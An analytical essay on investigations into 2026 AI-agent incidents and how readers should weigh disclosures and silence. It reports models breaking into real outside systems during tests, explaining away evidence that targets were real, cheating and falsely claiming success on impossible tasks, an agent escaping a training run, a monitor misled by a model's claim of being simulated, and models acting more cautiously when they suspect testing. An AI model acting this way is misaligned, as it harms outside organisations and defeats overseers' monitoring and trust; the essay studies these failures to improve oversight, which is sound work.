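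An investigation is meant to prevent the next incident, so it can reasonably continue until it reaches causes that nobody could change, or until the evidence runs out. The right stopping point also depends on the reader, since an engineer can repair a template and a legislature can set a standard. It is more troubling when the terms of access decide where an investigation stops. Investigators should disclose this in their report, because readers may otherwise assume that the investigators looked for broader causes and found none.

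The most serious objection in practice is that systemic causes are vague. "Poor safety culture" and "competitive pressure" can describe almost any company after almost any accident. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* notes that investigators in different industries report similar causes for very different accidents. Organisations may fail in similar ways, but investigators who share a theory might also find the same causes wherever they look.

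A systemic explanation should be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. The NTSB supported its criticism of Uber's safety culture with findings that the self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. Uber could have disputed the first finding by naming the manager and the second by producing review logs. Investigators who blame an AI incident on "the pace of development" should similarly identify a check that staff skipped, and compare how often they skipped it when they were under less pressure.

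## Which causes have published incident reports identified?

Few of the reports on the 2026 incidents include a comparison of that kind. Most developers identified a fault in a test environment and described a fix. Anthropic went furthest when, on 9 September, it traced its models' behaviour to their training. Six weeks earlier, it had given a much simpler explanation of the same incidents.

In the table, "deeper cause" means any cause beyond the immediate fault, and "test" means an experiment that could have disproved the proposed cause. The entries for Meta and Google are based on press coverage, so they may understate what those companies found.

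| Case | Immediate fault | Deeper cause | Test of the deeper cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's break-ins, July account | Internet access that neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew was open | Weak checks and monitoring at both | None | More monitoring, stricter checks on contractors |
| Claude's break-ins, August and September accounts | The same, plus prompts that set no boundaries | Biased reasoning, recklessness, flawed training tasks, too little alignment training | Partial: reruns and retrained models | Live blocking, rules for contractors, repaired training tasks, more alignment training |
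| Claude at UK AISI | None: UK AISI allowed internet access on purpose | The model's readiness to risk real harm to finish a task | Reruns tested the tendency, not its origin | A plan to detect and halt runs that leave their scope |
| Meta's test incident | Weak test environment and access controls | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Google's test incidents | Gemini treated real companies as part of a test | None reported | None reported | None reported |
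| METR's 44 incidents | Agents overreached or deceived people on hard tasks | Training incentives | None on the cases themselves | Routine monitoring, which METR says could catch all 44 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | An exposed internal service and leaked credentials | Early warnings whose significance leaders missed | None reported | Better security around such models |
| OpenAI, September disclosures | Agents reached a wiki and government websites, and one escaped a training run | None reported | None reported | Wider disclosure |

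### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to an open network connection. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped after recognising that its target was real.

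Later experiments undercut this. In Anthropic's reruns, the newest model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. The company also tested whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood its surroundings. It showed each piece of evidence the model had seen during the incident to a fresh copy, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence, so something about being partway through a task probably led it to the more convenient conclusion. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls the other main problem recklessness, because the models kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

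Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified its target as a real company but treated access as permitted because the company shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise. In reruns of the original transcript, it engaged with the company's systems about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. Anthropic's prompts had not stated which systems were in scope. This omission explains much of Opus 4.7's behaviour but less of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5 explained away evidence it had already identified.

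The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times, and also broke into an outside organisation's system. The software fault and the open connection both contributed to the incident.

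Anthropic also disclosed a decision that may have made Mythos 5 worse. It trained two versions of the model, one of them with some early alignment tasks, such as impossible problems where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. It left these tasks out of the second version's training and penalised that version for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose it because staff found it much more usable, but is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

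The evidence for this comes partly from a later experiment. On a 10-point scale where a higher score means more biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 midway through training and 4.1 at the end. Anthropic trained another version from the same midpoint with a broader set of alignment tasks, and that version averaged about 2.8. The result is only indirect evidence about the original decision, because Anthropic had left out a different set of tasks.

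Some of the causes Anthropic described in August were management failures. By spring 2026 the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as broken instructions or ways to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings, so flawed tasks stayed in training too long. Anthropic had also neglected to monitor evaluations properly, especially those that contractors ran. Anthropic does not explain who set the pace of production or whether release dates influenced it.

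### Irregular's part

The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases all involved the testing contractor Irregular. Anthropic named the firm in July and said in September that the same partner had built all four evaluations concerned. Of the other four main cases, three came from agents that OpenAI was running itself and one from a test by UK AISI. Irregular's arrangements are therefore a possible common cause for three of the seven main cases.

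It is unclear who should have closed the connection. Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said that neither side had known about the open access. It listed checks that either side could have made, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reading transcripts more thoroughly. It promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is commendable, but it does not settle what each side had believed or who had agreed to check.

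In September, Anthropic described the immediate cause as a configuration error in "a third-party evaluation environment". This is consistent with the July account, since a misunderstanding between two companies can lead one of them to misconfigure a network. But a reader who saw only the September description could easily conclude that the contractor, Irregular, was solely at fault.

Irregular has called for a discussion of standards for internet access, which is consistent with a misunderstanding about what the tests allowed. Its role also helps explain why similar cases appeared at three developers, though they came to light together partly because Irregular warned its customers in late July. PBS reported that Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, so both companies had a stake in how the review divided the blame.

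The UK AISI case is the best evidence that a shared contractor cannot fully explain the incidents. UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model attacked a real software project, without success. In UK AISI's follow-up tests, it often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic reran the model from one point in the transcript, it began the attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

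Other testers' records could also help show how much the contractor contributed to the incidents and how much the models did. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is mildly reassuring about METR's test environments, but Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, and METR's tests may have given agents fewer reasons to look beyond their targets.

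To address the contractor problem, Anthropic has set out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The default is a sealed environment whose configuration the tester verifies before each evaluation. Anthropic says testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, state what is in scope and monitor each run live. It advises them to phrase boundaries as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("you have no internet access"). The incidents showed that a model that finds a working connection after being told there is none has reason to doubt that the connection is real.

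### The 44 cases in METR's catalogue

The other possible common cause is training that rewards a model for appearing to succeed, whatever means it uses. Much of the evidence comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which, according to The Decoder, documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows that these incidents were not spread evenly across the four companies that took part.

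| Where METR found the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests on models that companies shared | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported privately and anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half of the cases in the catalogue come from Anthropic's documents, and 13 cases concern one model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR had an AI agent search public documents and included every case with enough detail, so a developer that describes its models' misbehaviour fully will have more entries than one that summarises it in a sentence. The 18 cases from METR's own tests are the ones its staff found most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Readers therefore cannot use the catalogue to compare companies or estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

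METR scored each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. It found both in 25 cases. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. But a catalogue of discovered incidents will tend to contain cases that monitoring could catch, since an agent that hid its tracks completely would not be in it. METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to catch or report much worse cases.

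The scores should also be treated with some caution because METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the cases within each level of severity, including seven of the model's own. Repeating the ranking with another developer's model would be an easy check.

The cases share a pattern. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. These agents appear to have been cheating to complete tasks rather than plotting to gain power, which fits what Wijk and colleagues found about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

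In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin argues that models learn to cheat in training because developers reward them for convincing a checker that they have solved a problem. If a model cheats and the checker misses it, training makes cheating more likely the next time. The incentive is strongest on impossible tasks, where honest work never earns the reward, so even a trick that gets past the checker one time in fifty earns more reward than honesty does.

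Wiblin's figures fit this account. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when METR made it hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. Both models, from different developers, misbehaved when honest success was difficult or impossible, as did the models in several of the break-ins. Many of OpenAI's agents in July had tasks with no legitimate solution, and some of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets.

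### Testing the training explanation

Similar cheating by different companies' models does not establish a common cause. Some of the similarity arises because METR chose hard tasks for its tests and then looked for cheating. The models also learn from much of the same public writing, including descriptions of hacking competitions and of people who cheat. All the leading developers apparently train their models by rewarding success, so nobody can compare them with one that does not.

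Experiments within one company can make up for the lack of a comparison. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on, or that reviewers found were open to cheating. It then placed this model in simulated incidents. Anthropic later reported that the model carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. None of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison did so.

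This is the strongest published evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to attack outside systems, but it does not show that the same thing happened at OpenAI. Anthropic chose the 80 tasks because they were flawed, while a normal training run includes many sound ones. The simulated attack was also deliberately easy, to measure willingness rather than skill.

The ordinary models' results also suggest that flawed tasks are only part of the explanation. Anthropic based another simulation on its own incidents and the UK AISI case. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other Claude models. If the industry's general approach to training determined the result, models from the same company should be more alike. The spread makes it more likely that particular choices matter a lot, such as the alignment tasks that Anthropic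 left out of Mythos 5's training.

According to Anthropic's training records, in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and justified it by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks on imitation websites, and a flaw had made the intended solution to some of these tasks unavailable. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. Such a bias would help explain Mythos 5's actions on the real internet. However, the behaviour became less common as training went on, which fits poorly with the idea that training rewarded it. Anthropic has not reported retraining the model without those tasks, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

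### Why some reports stop at the configuration

Anthropic had the same models and largely the same transcripts in July as in September, so neither the facts nor access to evidence can explain why its July report stopped where it did. The main difference was time. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, published a week later, and says its wish to disclose quickly limited the early analysis. Publishing a prompt but incomplete account and then a fuller one is a reasonable way to handle an incident, and better for the victims than waiting two months to disclose anything.

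The early explanation may become the permanent one, which would give readers little reason to ask about training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives misconfigured test environments as the only cause, although Anthropic had named the two alignment problems a day before the entry's date. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* still describes the earlier three incidents with the July label of "operational failure".

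At OpenAI, scope was a bigger obstacle for outsiders, because the agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded training and staff decisions. OpenAI itself faced no such limit, but there is still no public account of which rewards, if any, encouraged the behaviour, or of what the staff who let the tests continue had to consider.

Google had access to whatever records its model and Irregular had kept. Google's main reassurance is that Gemini stopped once it recognised real companies. Anthropic offered a similar reassurance in July about its research model, but in later reruns that model stopped only about one time in 18. Gemini may well behave better, but a single decision to stop is poor evidence either way. Google could settle this by publishing rerun results.

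UK AISI ran the test itself and could question the model afterwards, so it did not depend on a developer for the basic facts. But the behaviour originated in Anthropic's training. A government tester can show that such an attack can happen without a configuration error, but the developer still has to explain why one of its models is so much more likely than others to attempt one.

Anthropic's September report is persuasive partly because some of its findings are embarrassing. For example, the company disclosed that it chose the less aligned of two versions because staff preferred using it, and it had little to gain from saying so. The broader conclusion, that the incidents are a reason for more alignment research and for slowing the whole industry, suits Anthropic better because the company already favoured both. Anthropic also explained why its models misbehaved more fully than why nobody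 had verified the network. No outsider has yet published a check of the report's claims.

### Whether the remedies have worked

METR was supposed to provide that check. At the start of September, when ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* covered the new rules, METR's review at OpenAI was already public, but its review at Anthropic was only planned. Anthropic announced a signed agreement with METR on 9 September. If the initial eight-week period began then, it ended in early November, but METR had apparently published no report on the incidents by late November. The agreement allows extensions, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean something went wrong.

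METR published two other pieces on Anthropic that are easy to mistake for the incident investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal August risk report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but requested no redactions. The second is METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which The Indian Express says is separate from the incident investigation.

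Anthropic's own tests suggest that its newer models misuse outside resources less often. On 24 November it published the results of Siren, an evaluation that places models in deliberately weakened test environments. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the four newest models in between 0.6% and 1.6%. These figures are not estimates of how often models do this in everyday use. The researchers have trouble explaining the drop. The newest models mentioned the possibility of a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29–36% for the two older ones, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models being more cautious when they suspect they are being tested.

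The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's earlier response suggested "Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents". Anthropic's tests partly support this. Its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also accepted the model's statements that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely, and the company says its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably.

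A new disclosure does not necessarily mean that a remedy has failed, because the incident may have happened before the remedy was in place. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* covers further cases that Anthropic found while reviewing old evaluation transcripts. In one, dated 18 July, before the repairs, a model submitted a false tip to a police website. But some of the cases arose in ordinary tasks that sent models to live websites, so a fix for sealed hacking tests would not have prevented them. Anthropic has since dropped some of the evaluations, moved others offline and restricted the tools its models use to reach the web.

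OpenAI's record is more discouraging because its repairs did not stop agents from getting out. Agents got through the internal package service again within days of its repair in July, and another agent escaped from a training run in September. OpenAI noticed the September escape much faster, according to California's complaint.

It is hard to tell from a period without incidents whether a repair worked, because serious incidents are rare even when the fault is present. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. By a standard rule of thumb, if no incidents occur in *n* runs, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Anthropic would therefore need about 141,000 comparable runs without an incident to be confident that the rate had fallen. A few months without a reported incident mean little unless the developer also publishes how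 many tests it ran and how it searched them.

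## How much should a report, or the lack of one, change a reader's view?

A period without reported incidents may mean that there were none, that the developer did not look for them, or that it found some and did not report them. Since around 1981, economists have studied what outsiders should conclude when someone who may have bad news stays silent. Their answer depends mostly on whether the outsiders know that the news exists.

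### Silence about facts that everyone knows exist

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why a seller who cannot lie does best by telling buyers the true number. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. Buyers should likewise read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has the most to gain from misleading them.

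Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and everyone knows that each developer has its result. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer with more than 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25. Once readers realise this, developers with scores between 25 and 50 publish too, and the average among those still silent falls to 12.5. This continues down to zero, in a process economists call unravelling.

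Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for what he calls a persuasion game, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which data to show a buyer or a regulator. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he chooses to reveal must make his product look at least as good as it is. But buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so if they never underrate a product, they can't overrate one either. Their best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable.

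If AI developers were in this position, a ban on lying would achieve most of what a disclosure law would. But outsiders would have to be able to check every statement easily and know which things the developer has information about. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know," which few readers of a system card could do.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst one the salesman mentions. A reader could apply the same reasoning to a system card that quotes two of five outside evaluations, but only if the reader knows there were five.

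### Silence about facts that may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. In one of his cases, as described in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. A sender with bad evidence can then pretend to have none, which prevents unravelling (the process in which senders disclose because silence would be taken as bad news).

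Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, give a simple version of this model that makes it possible to work out how much stays hidden. A developer publishes its score only if the score is at least *x*, the score that readers would assume if it stayed silent. Readers who understand this will set *x* to the average across two groups: developers with no result, and developers hiding a result below *x*. If *p* is the chance that a result exists and scores are equally likely from 0 to 100, then

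*x* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*x*/100) × (*x*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*x*/100)]

| Chance that a result exists | Scores the developer hides | What readers should assume from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 41 | 41 |
| 90% | below 24 | 24 |
| 99% | below 9 | 9 |
| 100% | none | 0 |

Even when readers are 99% sure that a result exists, the worst 9% of results, which a regulator would most want to see, stay hidden.

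Readers can learn little from the absence of a report if they can't tell why it is absent. The public could infer little from Google's silence in August 2026 because it did not know that Google had heard about Gemini's break-ins. METR's Frontier Risk Report let companies withdraw without notice, so readers can't tell whether a company missing from it withdrew or never took part. Similarly, a short list of incidents in a public database may mean that few incidents occurred or that few were reported.

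One developer's disclosure can change how readers should interpret another's silence. Acharya and colleagues describe an earlier model by Dye and Sridhar in which firms tend to get their information at the same time, so once some disclose, investors suspect the rest of hiding bad news. When Anthropic named Irregular in July, anyone who knew that Google was also a customer had reason to ask Google about its own tests.

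In Acharya and colleagues' own model, a firm with moderately bad news may hold it back until other bad news has lowered expectations, because admitting it then does the firm less harm. Admissions can therefore cluster even when incidents do not. The disclosures after the Hugging Face attack fit this pattern, but they probably happened more because the attack made developers search their records.

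Developers can also have innocent reasons to withhold a report, such as protecting a trade secret. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model all such reasons as a cost of disclosure that only the sender knows, and treat having no information as an infinite cost. They fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that companies volunteer a good deal of bad news, which the classic models without random costs would rule out. One candid admission is therefore limited evidence of general candour, because a developer may reveal an embarrassing fact when disclosing it would do the developer little harm, and still hide another when disclosing it would do a lot.

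Inconclusive tests also make bad results easier to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test sometimes produces no clear answer. The seller announces good results and stays silent otherwise, so buyers can't tell whether silence means the result was bad or the test was inconclusive. AI evaluations are often inconclusive, so silence about them can often be explained this way, and sometimes the explanation will be true.

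### Do people discount silence enough?

In the theory, readers reason correctly about silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it, and the receiver then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so full unravelling did not happen. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence.

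In the safety-score example, if the results certainly exist, a reader who takes silence to mean an average score of 50 overestimates the silent developers by 25 points on average. Repeated feedback would correct this error, but people who follow AI developers get very little feedback because withheld reports seldom come out later. Still, a laboratory game is an imperfect guide to how a regulator with expert staff would behave.

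Professional investors may make the same mistake. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* models a stock market in which prices do not fully reflect what silence implies, and tests its predictions on companies' earnings guidance. In the model, this mispricing puts less pressure on firms to disclose, so they disclose less. A trusting public that misreads silence would therefore also receive fewer disclosures.

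### An example with 1,000 developers

The invented numbers below illustrate how much each kind of evidence can change a reader's view. Of 1,000 hypothetical developers, 200 (20%) have a serious hidden failure. An evaluator examines all 1,000, finds the failure at half of those 200, and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other 800.

| | Adverse report | Clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 200 developers with a failure | 100 | 100 |
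| 800 developers without one | 40 | 760 |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI developers have a failure, and an evaluator gives adverse reports to half of those 200 and to 5% of the other 800. Of the 860 developers with a clean report, 100 have a failure, so a clean report lowers the chance of a failure from 20% to about 12%. An adverse report raises it to about 71%, since 100 of the 140 developers with one have a failure. If a second, independent evaluator with the same accuracy also gives a clean report, the chance falls to about 6%, since 50 of the 772 developers with two clean reports have a failure.

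Now suppose that developers can block publication, and that they block 60% of adverse reports and 10% of clean ones. That is 84 adverse reports and 86 clean ones. Of these 170 missing reports, 70 concern developers with a failure. Readers who know that an evaluation took place but see no report should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a failure from 20% to about 41%.

If nobody outside knew about the evaluation, readers learn nothing and stay at 20%. A reader who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a secret evaluation should move only to about 20.4%.

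The 41% depends heavily on how often developers block clean reports. If they never did, a missing report would raise the chance to 71%, as much as a published adverse report would. If they blocked half of all clean reports, perhaps for fear of leaks, a missing report would raise it only to about 21%. Developers with something to hide therefore benefit when others often block clean reports.

Giving developers a right to approve a report's text makes even the published reports less informative. When developers in this example only block reports, a clean report that does appear still lowers the chance that the developer has a failure to 12%, because developers block the same share of clean reports whether or not they have a failure. But suppose that instead of blocking 60% of adverse reports, developers negotiate over the wording until those reports read as clean. Readers would then see 944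 clean reports, 160 of them about developers with a failure, and each would lower the chance only to about 17%.

Developers can also choose which of several reports to publish. If a developer secretly commissions three independent evaluations and publishes one clean report if any of the three is clean, that report lowers the chance only to about 18%.

### How to count accounts that share a source

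In this example, each independent clean report multiplies the odds of a failure by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Ten newspaper articles about one clean report should together multiply the odds by 0.53 only once, because the articles would have appeared whether or not the report was right. A reader who counted them as ten reports would put the chance of a failure at about 1 in 2,500 instead of 12%. An article should change the estimate further only if the journalist found evidence the evaluator had not used, such as a document or a witness.

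The results of two evaluators who use the same data are only partly independent. If a developer gives both the same selection of transcripts and none of them shows the failure, both evaluators will miss it. To quantify this, suppose that the second evaluator's result repeats the first's some of the time and is independent otherwise.

| How often the second result repeats the first | Chance of a failure after two clean reports |
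|---|---|
| Never | 6% |
| Half the time | 9% |
| 80% of the time | 11% |
| Always | 12% |

A second evaluator adds the most information when it has different evidence from the first, as Hugging Face did when it examined its own servers while OpenAI held the agents' transcripts. Even with separate data, it can add less if shared funders lead both evaluators to study the same questions.

Shared funding or a shared need for access may also make evaluators lenient. Suppose that a lenient evaluator reports only 30% of real failures and raises false alarms about 1% of sound developers. A clean report from this evaluator lowers the chance of a failure only to 15%, but an adverse report raises that chance to 88%, compared with 71% if the ordinary evaluator had issued it. Readers should therefore give extra weight to findings that an evaluator had reasons to avoid, such as METR's conclusion that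 the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

### What a report must state

A reader cannot do this arithmetic without knowing how often the evaluator's method catches real failures. If it catches one in ten, a report of "no evidence of sabotage" should lower the reader's estimate of the chance of sabotage from 20% to 19%. If it catches nine in ten, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Evaluators can estimate this rate by planting known failures and counting how many their method finds. They can estimate the rate of false alarms by running the method on cases known to have no failures.

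A report should also state:

- which version of the model the evaluator tested, and with which safeguards
- when the tests took place
- how many runs or records the evaluator examined, out of how many, and who selected them
- who could block, delay or change the report, what they removed, and whether the conclusions depend on it
- who paid, and what data, staff and funders the evaluator shares with others who reported on the same question
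- whether the developer engaged anyone else on that question who has not reported.

A reader should suspect that an undated test result is old, particularly when developers change their models every few weeks. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a similar situation, in which people hold accurate but ageing observations and can pay to certify the observations' age. Only those with fresh observations do so.

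An evaluator may not know about the developer's other engagements, so the developer has to disclose them. It could announce each one at the start, with its scope and a due date, much as OpenAI did for some of its November assessments. Readers would then know to expect a report.

A late report is weaker evidence than a blocked one, since investigations overrun for many reasons. A reader would be wrong, for example, to apply the 41% to METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents just because the report seems late. A short notice from METR that the work was continuing and nobody had blocked it would remove most of the doubt.
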